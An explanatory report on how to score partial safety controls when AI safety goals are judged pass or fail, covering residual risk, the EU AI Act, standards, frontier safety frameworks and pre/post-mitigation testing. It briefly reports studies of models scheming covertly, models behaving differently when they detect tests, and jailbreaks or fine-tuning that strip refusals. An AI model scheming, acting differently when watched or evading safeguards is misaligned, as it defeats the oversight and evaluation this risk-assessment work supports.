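# How to score partial safety measures when a safety goal is judged pass or fail

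## Why partial controls are hard to score

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often want a yes-or-no answer about whether a system meets its safety goal. A safety goal is the statement they judge the system against, such as "serious incidents stay below one a year". The acceptance criterion, or pass line, separates a pass from a fail and can be a level of risk or a list of requirements.

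Measures that reduce risk rarely fit a pass-or-fail format. A content filter catches most harmful requests and misses the rest. A rule about staff access is in force in one office but not yet in the others. These are partial controls, which act on only some parts of a risk or lower a part without removing it. An assessor has to decide how much risk reduction, or how many points, to credit them with, and two careful assessors with the same facts can reach opposite verdicts.

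### Risk before and after controls

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety engineers define it this way, and so does the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A sub-risk is one part of a larger risk, such as a single route by which harm could occur. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. This definition is deliberately broad. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a standard for measuring how well security controls work, counts laws, policies, people and physical structures as controls, as well as software.

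Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for any controls. TechTarget, an IT trade publication, describes it as the risk when no one has tried to mitigate it. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a near-equivalent term, *total risk*, as the potential for an adverse event if nobody takes mitigating action. For most working systems, assessors have to estimate inherent risk because hardly anyone runs a product with every safeguard off.

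Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of the term, and they count only measures already carried out. One refers to security measures that have been applied, and another to risk responses that have been "documented and performed". A control that exists only in a plan therefore does not reduce residual risk.

Safety measures nearly always leave some residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which always carries some risk of a radiological spill, however small. In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Requiring zero risk would fail every nuclear plant, so it is more useful to ask how much risk remains and whether that amount is acceptable.

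### Who asks for the verdict

An auditor is a qualified party who examines a company's records, technology and claims on behalf of users, investors, insurers and policymakers, who cannot inspect them themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. An auditor can verify a company's claim that it runs a filter, then evaluate the system and find that the filter still leaves a good deal of risk.

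Red-team reports are narrower. A red team tries to draw harmful outputs from a system, and the developer uses the findings before release and publishes a summary in a system card (a public description of the system's properties and risks). The findings can inform a pass-or-fail verdict, but they don't provide one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that these exercises stop once harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could do anything with it, and that the reports rarely compare the result with what the same person could manage with an ordinary web search. It is also disputed whether the scores count as measurements. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can lay the groundwork for quantitative tests.

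Conformity assessment is part of product law. Under the EU's AI Act, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then uses the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, to show buyers and authorities that the system conforms. The result is binary by design because a product is either allowed to carry the mark or not.

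In a safety case, the developer makes a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method began formally in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Readers at the company or a regulator decide whether to accept the remaining risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments, companies and researchers have all recommended safety cases as a key input to AI release decisions, although methods for building them remain immature. Of the four formats, the safety case has the most room for a partial control, because the developer can explain what the control does and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable, but the reader must still accept or reject the conclusion.

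### Four meanings of "partial"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word itself, which people use for four different situations.

The control may act on only some routes to harm, which leaves a gap in coverage. Coverage is the share of the risk, or of the routes to harm, that a control acts on at all. The FAIR Institute gives the example of a firewall that protects only some of a company's internet-facing servers.

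A partial control may act everywhere but stop only some harmful attempts, as when a filter reads every request and blocks nine in ten harmful ones. Its effectiveness, the share of harmful attempts it stops where it acts, is limited. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. A training method in that work cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer may end up accepting the remainder as residual risk.

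A control may be partial because the developer has installed only some of it, for example an access check that runs in two of five offices while the other three wait for the next software update. Controls that have only been promised also count as partial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks. The median score for measures against loss of control over AI systems was 6%, and the documents tended to describe research directions instead of concrete measures. As the study acknowledges, this may reflect honest uncertainty about what works, but a research direction does not yet provide any protection.

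Finally, the evidence may be weak. If a filter has passed one small test and nobody has checked it since, it could be excellent, but the assessor can't know. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result can show when harm is rare. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a system produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. An assessor who started at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. If the rates were ten times higher (one in 100 against one in 200), the same result would reduce that probability to about 7%. So a test that gives strong evidence about a common harm can be nearly worthless for a rare one. Both percentages assume that the prompts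 behave like independent trials and that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. The second assumption has become less reliable, because models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

A calculation shows why these situations call for different credit. Suppose a single route would lead to four serious incidents a year, spread evenly, and someone describes the control on it as "half there".

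- If the control acts on half the user accounts and stops everything on them, two incidents a year remain, all of them through the unprotected accounts.
- If it acts on every account and stops every second attempt, two remain again, scattered across all accounts.
- If it stops everything but the developer switches it on only in July, two remain this year and none next year.
- If the doubt concerns the evidence, two is just the middle of a range. The control may stop all four incidents or none.

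For the coverage gap, the assessor can give full credit inside the boundary and should give none outside it. The assessor should also be cautious because people who mean harm can seek out the unprotected accounts, and the two remaining incidents may then become three. A control with limited effectiveness gets credit in proportion to its measured rate. A half-finished installation gets credit for what runs today, with a date set for the rest. When the evidence is weak, the assessor should give cautious credit and ask for more testing. A stronger control would not help, because its strength would also be unknown. A score of "50%" could describe any of these four cases, so the reader can't tell from it which problem to fix.

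### The example assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a general-purpose AI assistant that can lead to harm by three routes: a chat page for the public, a developer interface that other firms connect their software to, and a separate platform for outside contractors. "Serious incident" has the same meaning as in the AI Act, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. For simplicity, every incident counts as equally severe, so the expected number of incidents a year can represent the risk.

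The company's safety goal is at most 1.0 expected serious incidents a year across all routes. Its only control is a filter that reads requests and blocks harmful ones. The filter does not run on the contractor platform.

| Route | Expected incidents a year without controls | Share the filter stops | Expected incidents a year with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | 6 | 95% | 0.3 |
| Developer interface | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
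| Contractor platform | 1 | none | 1.0 |
| Total | 10 | 84% | 1.6 |

Each figure in the last column is the inherent risk on that route multiplied by the share that gets past the filter:

6 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 1.00 = 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.6

The total is a plain sum when there is a single control, but several controls on the same route need more care. The 84% is also the product of the two quantities defined above, coverage and effectiveness. The filter acts on routes that carry 9 of the 10 expected incidents, so its coverage is 90%. It prevents 8.4 of those 9, so its effectiveness is about 93%. Counted by routes instead of incidents, coverage is only two out of three, which is one reason to state the unit with every coverage figure.

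These numbers are long-run averages. If incidents occur independently, a system that averages 1.6 a year will have none in about one year in five, so a first year without incidents would not prove that the company had met its goal.

Now let three assessors judge the assistant, each with a different pass line.

The first works from a checklist with the line "a filter is in place". The assistant has a filter, so it passes. This is verification in Brundage and colleagues' sense, and the claim is true. The FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* contrasts checking whether a control is present with checking whether it works as intended. Anti-malware software that is out of date would also pass a check for presence.

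The second assessor requires that every route be covered. The contractor platform has no filter, and the assistant fails.

A third estimates the residual risk and compares it with the goal. The filter has removed 84% of the risk, leaving 1.6 expected incidents a year. The goal is 1.0, so the assistant misses it by 0.6.

None of the three assessors made a factual mistake, but only the third used the company's actual goal. The checklist has no place to record that the filter is absent from the contractor platform. The assessor who requires full coverage finds the open route but has no way to tell whether it matters. If the contractor platform had carried 0.01 expected incidents a year instead of 1, the total would have been 0.61, well within the goal, but this assessor would still have given a fail.

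### Two errors to avoid

One error is to give no credit for real risk reduction. A bare "fail" gives the assistant the same score with its filter (1.6 expected incidents a year) as without it (10). A buyer comparing two failed products can't see that one is about six times as dangerous as the other, and a developer who can't close every route at once has less reason to start closing them.

The opposite error is to give credit in a way that hides an open route. "84% of the risk removed" sounds like success, but the contractor platform is as exposed as it was before the company bought the filter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole that comes from treating one part as if it were enough. Merging scores can lead to a similar mistake. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* describes organisations that add their score for detecting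 malicious code to their score for scanning their own systems for weaknesses. The two activities have different purposes, so the combined number misrepresents how secure the organisation is.

Some trades between routes are legitimate, however. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle that a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it. They also say that for the most capable AI systems, it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the overall risk unacceptable. The example assistant's goal limits the total across routes, so it permits such trades, but they help the company little because the contractor platform alone uses up the whole allowance of 1.0. Even a perfect filter on the other two routes would only bring the total down to the pass line. With the current filter, the company would have to cut the contractor platform's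 share from 1.0 to 0.4 to pass.

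## Finding the pass line in laws, standards and company frameworks

The three assessors of the example assistant disagreed because each used a different pass line. Before scoring a control, an assessor has to find out what level of risk counts as acceptable, who chose that level, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the test results. The answers can come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own safety framework. Most of these texts use the word "acceptable" without giving a number, so someone else has to set it.

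### The residual risk test in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. The test for residual risk applies to the high-risk tier, which includes software that ranks job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. A general-purpose assistant normally falls outside that tier unless someone uses it for a listed purpose, but the example assistant's figures can still show how the test works.

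Under *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's page, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must run a risk management system for the product's whole life. Its controls must bring both the residual risk of each hazard (source of harm) and the overall residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The provider has to pass both tests, so a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

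The Article gives providers wide scope to use partial controls. Providers must first design risks out or reduce them as far as is technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they add controls "where appropriate", then give information and, if needed, training to the organisations that use the system. They must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the company in the example couldn't exclude the contractor platform from the calculation because a contract forbids harmful requests.

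Article 9 also requires the threshold to be set in advance, with testing done against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". If the company measured 1.6 expected incidents a year and then announced that anything under 2.0 was acceptable, it would have chosen its threshold to fit the result.

The Article lacks a number, or even a method for choosing one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's original proposal on this point and called its approach to acceptability unworkable. They supported European Parliament amendments that would have brought reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations into the judgement, along with more guidance from regulators and more say for the people affected.

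Lawmakers moved some way in that direction. They softened the duty to reduce risks from "as far as possible" to "technically feasible", and they limited Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But the final text has no explicit cost-benefit test. A control can be technically feasible but far too expensive for the benefit it brings, and Article 9 gives assessors little guidance on whether a provider may leave it out.

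### Who checks the provider's judgement

The provider is the first to judge what is acceptable, and in many cases nobody outside the company reviews that judgement before sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the conformity assessment procedures, which depend on the type of system.

For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including education, employment and border control, the provider assesses its own system through "internal control". Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where applicable, the European Commission's common specifications. If a provider has applied only part of a harmonised standard, its biometric system doesn't automatically fail, but a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must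 assess it instead.

AI systems in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, follow the assessment procedure in those laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires that assessment to also cover the AI requirements and the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can do this only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

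Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reads the provider's paperwork and can require further evidence or tests. It must run tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can examine training and test data where relevant. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, it can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). After the assessment, it either issues a certificate or refuses, giving detailed reasons.

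The notified body can issue a certificate only if the system already conforms to the requirements, so a system that meets most of them cannot get a partial certificate. The certificate may carry conditions for its validity, but these do not allow a system with gaps to pass. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for Annex III systems. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem.

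### What harmonised standards add

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission assesses the standard positively, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to a Commission reply that the European Ombudsman has published, manufacturers who rely on such a standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

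The first standard written for the AI Act is EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for it, describe it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a set of requirements for quality management. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider can meet every requirement and still have an unacceptable amount of risk left, because a quality management system covers how a company works and doesn't measure the harm its product causes.

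CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is the standard that bears most directly on the pass line, and it is still a draft. It has separate clauses for the residual risk of individual hazards and for the overall residual risk, matching the two tests in Article 9. It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The provider's management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and an annex covers the evidence supporting them. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's standards body scheduled public comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

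If the final version keeps this approach, two providers of similar products could both follow the standard with different pass lines. An assessor could use the standard to decide whether a provider chose its line by a sound process, but would still have to judge whether 1.0 serious incidents a year is too many.

### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. The main dates are now these:

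| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules, including Article 9, apply to Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies working under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I |
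| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market earlier |

An assessor working in December 2026 can judge a system against Article 9, but a provider whose system falls short isn't yet breaking the law. Some systems may never have to meet it. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new units of an unchanged design.

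### Working with two limits

The example assistant has a goal for its total risk but no limit for each route. Suppose the company imitates the two tests in Article 9 by treating each route as a hazard and limiting each to 0.5 expected serious incidents a year, while keeping the overall limit at 1.0. The table applies both limits to the current assistant and three alternatives.

| Version | Public chat | Developer interface | Contractor platform | Total | Each route at most 0.5? | Total at most 1.0? |
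|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Fail | Fail |
| Even spread | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Pass | Fail |
| One weak route | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Fail | Pass |
| Contractor platform improved | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Pass | Pass |

The current assistant fails on the contractor platform and in total. The version with an even spread passes on every route but fails overall because its total is 1.3. An assessor who checked the routes one at a time might approve it. Three routes each exactly at the limit would add up to 1.5. For the route limits alone to guarantee a total of no more than 1.0, the company would have to set them at about 0.33.

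The version with one weak route shows why an overall limit isn't enough either. Its total of 0.9 is well within the goal, but nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from the contractor platform. If the people harmed through that platform are a distinct group, they face far more risk than everyone else, and the total doesn't show this.

Whether each route passes depends on where someone draws the boundaries between routes. Suppose the company relabels its contractor platform as two platforms, one for each of two contracting firms, with 0.5 expected incidents a year on each. Every route now passes, but the system hasn't changed and its total of 1.6 still fails. An assessor should settle the list of hazards before seeing the results and treat any later split with suspicion. Later mergers deserve the same suspicion, because under a rule that averaged the risk across routes, a provider could dilute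 a bad route by combining it with a good one.

### How medical device makers weigh benefit

Medical device makers have used a similar pair of tests for years. Their main international standard for risk management is ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. The draft AI standard takes its definition of a "risk management file" from ISO 14971 and has a very similar structure. ISO 14971 also leaves the manufacturer to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

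The manufacturer sets its criteria in a plan, adds controls and then compares each residual risk with the criteria. If a risk is still too high and further control isn't practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh it. For example, an implanted defibrillator sometimes gives a patient an unnecessary shock, but doctors and patients accept this because the device can also restart a heart that would otherwise stop. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use.

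After dealing with the individual risks, the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk against the benefits. The standard doesn't require the manufacturer to add up numbers, because a burn and a delayed diagnosis have no natural common unit. But the manufacturer must choose its method and criteria in advance.

This approach can give a partial control more credit than a fixed limit can. The version of the assistant with 1.3 expected incidents a year would fail a fixed limit of 1.0, whatever the company argued. Under this approach, the company could argue to an assessor that no practicable measure remained and that the product's benefits justified the extra 0.3.

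Weighing benefit against risk is also easier to abuse with AI. A patient with a defibrillator gets the benefit and most of the risk, and usually consents on a doctor's advice, whereas a person harmed through an AI assistant may never have used it. The assistant's benefits are also spread over many small uses, such as drafting emails and fixing code, so a company can make the total look very large by counting them all. If a provider relies on benefit, an assessor should ask who receives it, who bears the risk, and whether a safer version of the product would provide nearly the same benefit. The extra benefit from leaving a filter off the contractor platform is probably small, even if the assistant as a whole is extremely useful.

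### Three bands instead of a single line

British safety regulation has another way to credit partial reduction. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set it out most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It divides risk into three bands:

- In the unacceptable band, the activity can't normally go ahead, whatever its benefits. HSE suggested a boundary of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk.
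- In the tolerable band, the activity can go ahead only if the people responsible have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable, often shortened to ALARP.
- In the broadly acceptable band, below about 1 in a million a year, regulators don't usually press for more, although the legal duty to take reasonable precautions continues.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal held that a precaution is "reasonably practicable" unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer may therefore have to take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never fixed a ratio for what counts as "gross".

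Suppose the example assistant's company sets the top of the tolerable band at its existing limit of 1.0 expected serious incidents a year and the bottom at 0.1. These invented figures apply to the whole system, whereas HSE's boundaries concern one person's chance of death. At 1.6 expected incidents a year, the assistant is in the unacceptable band. Its filter has removed 84% of the inherent risk, but that is not enough to allow it to operate.

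Now the company installs a filter that stops 60% of harmful attempts on the contractor platform. The platform's risk falls from 1.0 to 0.4, and the total falls to 1.0. With a single pass line, the company could stop at this point. Under the British approach, it has only reached the top of the tolerable band and has to consider what else it could do.

The company is considering two measures. A new access check would cost €100,000 a year and prevent 0.2 incidents a year, or €500,000 for each incident avoided. The second measure would cost €3 million a year and prevent 0.05 incidents a year, or €60 million for each incident avoided. If the company values avoiding a serious incident at €2 million, it must install the access check, which brings the total down to 0.8 incidents a year. It can reasonably decline the second measure, which costs 30 times as much as the harm it would prevent.

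A partial control counts in this system because the company must adopt it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction, even when the risk is already below the limit. But partial controls don't change the limit itself. ISO 14971 is more lenient about exceeding the limit, since benefit can justify a residual risk above the manufacturer's own criteria.

The bands are difficult to use for AI for two reasons. First, someone has to estimate the risk well enough to place a system in one of them, and for severe but rare harms the uncertainty may span all three. Second, British regulators rely heavily on established good practice so that companies don't need a fresh cost-benefit analysis for every safety measure, and AI developers have less established practice to draw on. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard refers providers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and excludes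 research that is still experimental. For a new type of AI system, nearly all of the useful safeguards might be experimental.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code for general-purpose AI

Article 9 covers finished systems with high-risk uses. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which companies adapt to thousands of uses, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come from the models' capabilities. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the closest thing in EU law to instructions for drawing a pass line for such a model.

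The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must cover: loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For cyber offence, a low tier might describe a model that makes a skilled attacker faster, and a higher tier one that can run a whole attack alone. For other systemic risks, a provider can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

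A capability tier is closer to a measure of inherent risk than of residual risk. Blocking harmful requests doesn't make the underlying model less capable, so a filter may leave the tier unchanged. To reach a verdict, the provider has to judge whether the risk is acceptable given both the tier and the safeguards required at that tier. The code requires the provider to outline in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier. The provider must also justify why its approach makes each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, which are the same two tests as in Article 9.

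Providers must also include a safety margin, a gap between the estimated risk and the pass line that allows for error. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of what it can do, and that people may get round the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the company behind the example assistant chose a margin of 0.2 below the goal of 1.0, it would need an estimated total of 0.8 or less to pass, so an estimate of 0.9 would fail.

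If a provider judges the risk unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will be, it has to act before continuing to develop, release or use the model. It might add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or withdraw the model, and it then assesses the risk again. A partial control can change the judgment from unacceptable to acceptable, but only through a new assessment that shows how much difference the control makes.

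The code also covers who makes the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assessor should find out whether the person who owns a risk is also the only one confirming that it is acceptable. If so, there is no independent check on whether the risk meets the pass line.

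### Tiers with numbers

The code allows providers to add estimates of risk to their capability tiers. Other industries have used numerical pass lines for decades. For instance, regulators of large passenger aircraft expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered whether AI developers could do the same. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They also argued that regulators are ultimately best suited to decide how much risk is acceptable.

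This division of labour makes sense. Without a risk threshold, no one can explain why a company drew its capability line where it did. But if a release depends on a risk estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten, the company's staff will be tempted to adjust the estimate.

Numerical tiers also hide differences within each tier. Suppose the company sorts systems into tier 1 (up to 0.1 expected incidents a year), tier 2 (up to 1.0) and tier 3 (anything higher). The assistant is in tier 3 with or without the filter, so the tier doesn't reflect the filter's benefit any more than a bare "fail" would. Yet a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 would move a system from tier 3 to tier 2 with almost no improvement in safety. The assessor can avoid both problems by reporting the estimate next to the tier.

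### Vague words in developers' frameworks

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that state when a model needs stronger safeguards and when the company may release it. Developers revise them often, and a wording change can move a pass line. An assessor therefore has to record which version applied on the day of the decision.

Capability thresholds can be fairly detailed, but the pass line for residual risk is often only one or two words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with "High" capability. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no probability for "sufficiently". Google DeepMind's September 2025 update to its *Frontier Safety Framework* described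 reviews that show how the company has reduced risks to "manageable levels".

Two teams could read "sufficiently minimize" and reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence without either breaking the rule. Such wording still has some value, because it requires the company to make a judgement, and outsiders can challenge the reasons if the company records them. A numerical limit might be falsely precise, because a company that promised a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would have no good way to show that it had kept its promise.

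A number helps only if it measures the right thing. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework with a numerical criterion for some dangerous subjects, which required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. An outsider can check that, but it limits how much gets past the safeguards, not the harm that results. In the example, the filter on the public chat lets through exactly 5% of harmful attempts, so it would narrowly fail. If the company got the rate down to 4% on all three routes, the total would be 0.4 expected incidents a year, well within the goal. But if the inherent risk were 100 incidents a year instead of 10, the same 4% would leave 4.0 incidents a year, far above the goal, even though the filter would still meet the criterion.

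Regulators have so far had to work largely with the companies' definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but that compliance and safety still partly depend on providers' own criteria. She argues that providers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help an assessor find the pass line, although a provider could still choose a lax one and disclose it properly.

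GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Providers have also concentrated on standard public releases and paid less consistent attention to settings such as trusted access programmes, even though such settings can materially change a model's risk. Like the contractor platform in the example, these programmes are a separate route that can be overlooked when attention is on the main product.

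If a framework's only criterion is the word "acceptable", an assessor can ask the company what criterion its staff actually used and request a dated record of it. If there was no such criterion, the assessor can still estimate the residual risk and compare it with a stated reference level, but calling the result a "pass" would be misleading.

### Pass lines that depend on competitors

Some frameworks allow a company to adjust its safeguards according to what other developers do. OpenAI's April 2025 version let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI could do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledged the change publicly, and its safeguards remained more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a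 similar provision, on the reasoning that if another developer had already created a serious risk, Anthropic's own contribution would be small. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 also compared models with what was already available, and reserved its most severe category for those that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

The argument for these provisions is that if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, a company that withholds its product prevents little harm and deprives ordinary users of something useful. A cautious developer may also lose customers to a careless one, which could leave the public worse off.

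The objection is that small accepted increases accumulate. Suppose companies adopt a rule that a new product may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest similar product on sale. A rival of the example company has an assistant with 1.5 expected incidents a year, which sets the limit at 1.65. The example assistant, at 1.6, passes even though it exceeds its safety goal by 60%. If each later product uses its full allowance, the next will carry 1.76 expected incidents a year, the one after that 1.94, and the fifth about 2.58, which is more than two and a half times what the original goal allowed.

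OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would prevent that spiral, because each newcomer has to be safer than the product it points to. But the total number of incidents could still rise. If the rival's assistant leads to 1.5 incidents a year and the newcomer's to 1.4, the two together could lead to 2.9, or to about 1.5 if the second product only draws misusers away from the first. The total depends on whether the new product is cheaper, easier to use or better at the harmful task, and on how many people it reaches. A company that relies on a comparison should have evidence on these points. It also needs to know its rival's residual risk, which few outsiders can measure.

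The limits in EU law don't cover this kind of growth either, because the overall test in Article 9 applies to one provider's system and the one in the code applies to one provider's model. Ten assistants could each meet a limit of 1.0 serious incidents a year and together lead to ten. A company can at least keep its own pass line from drifting if it compares each new product with a fixed reference, such as the risk level on a stated date, and also keeps an absolute limit. For the example assistant, that limit stays at 1.0 whatever its rivals release.

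## Measuring how much risk each control removes

Comparing the example assistant with its pass line requires measuring its filter's effect. This report has so far given figures for that effect, 95% on the public chat and 90% on the developer interface, without deriving them. In practice, each figure comes from comparing two tests, one with the filter off and one with it on.

### Testing with the controls off and on

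*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should test their models with the safety controls off and again with them on, and report both results. A test with the controls off estimates the harm people could do if the controls failed. That might happen if someone used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards), removed the model's refusals through a fine-tuning service that lets customers retrain it, or stole a copy of its parameters. A test with the controls on estimates the harm people can do through the product as sold. That estimate is only a lower bound, because testers never find every way around the controls.

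A developer can disconnect a filter, but refusals are trained into the model, so removing them may require a separate "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their controls on, possibly because they had no access to anything else. One exception is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the interface's biological content filter off. Comparing a run like that with a filtered run shows what the filter adds, but not what refusal training adds, because the training affects both runs.

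The two tests can each come out high or low, which gives four combinations:

| Dangerous capability, controls off | Harmful requests answered, controls on | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Minimal risk, probably even if the developer publishes the model's parameters |
| Low | Many | Possibly safe to release now, but the controls need work before a more capable model arrives |
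| High | Few | Possibly safe behind the developer's own interface, with restrictions and strong protection against theft |
| High | Many | Not ready for any release until the controls improve |

How much credit the controls deserve depends on both the model's dangerous capability and how often it refuses harmful requests. If the model has little dangerous capability, the risk is low whether or not it refuses, so an assessor shouldn't credit the refusals for the low risk. If capability is high and the model answers few harmful requests, the controls are nearly all that keeps the risk low, so the assessor should test them hardest.

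In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues tried this on four commercial models. They had no versions without safety controls, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as plainly dangerous requests and counted how many each model answered. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75% on WMDP-Chem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4o answered about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models each answered fewer than 15%.

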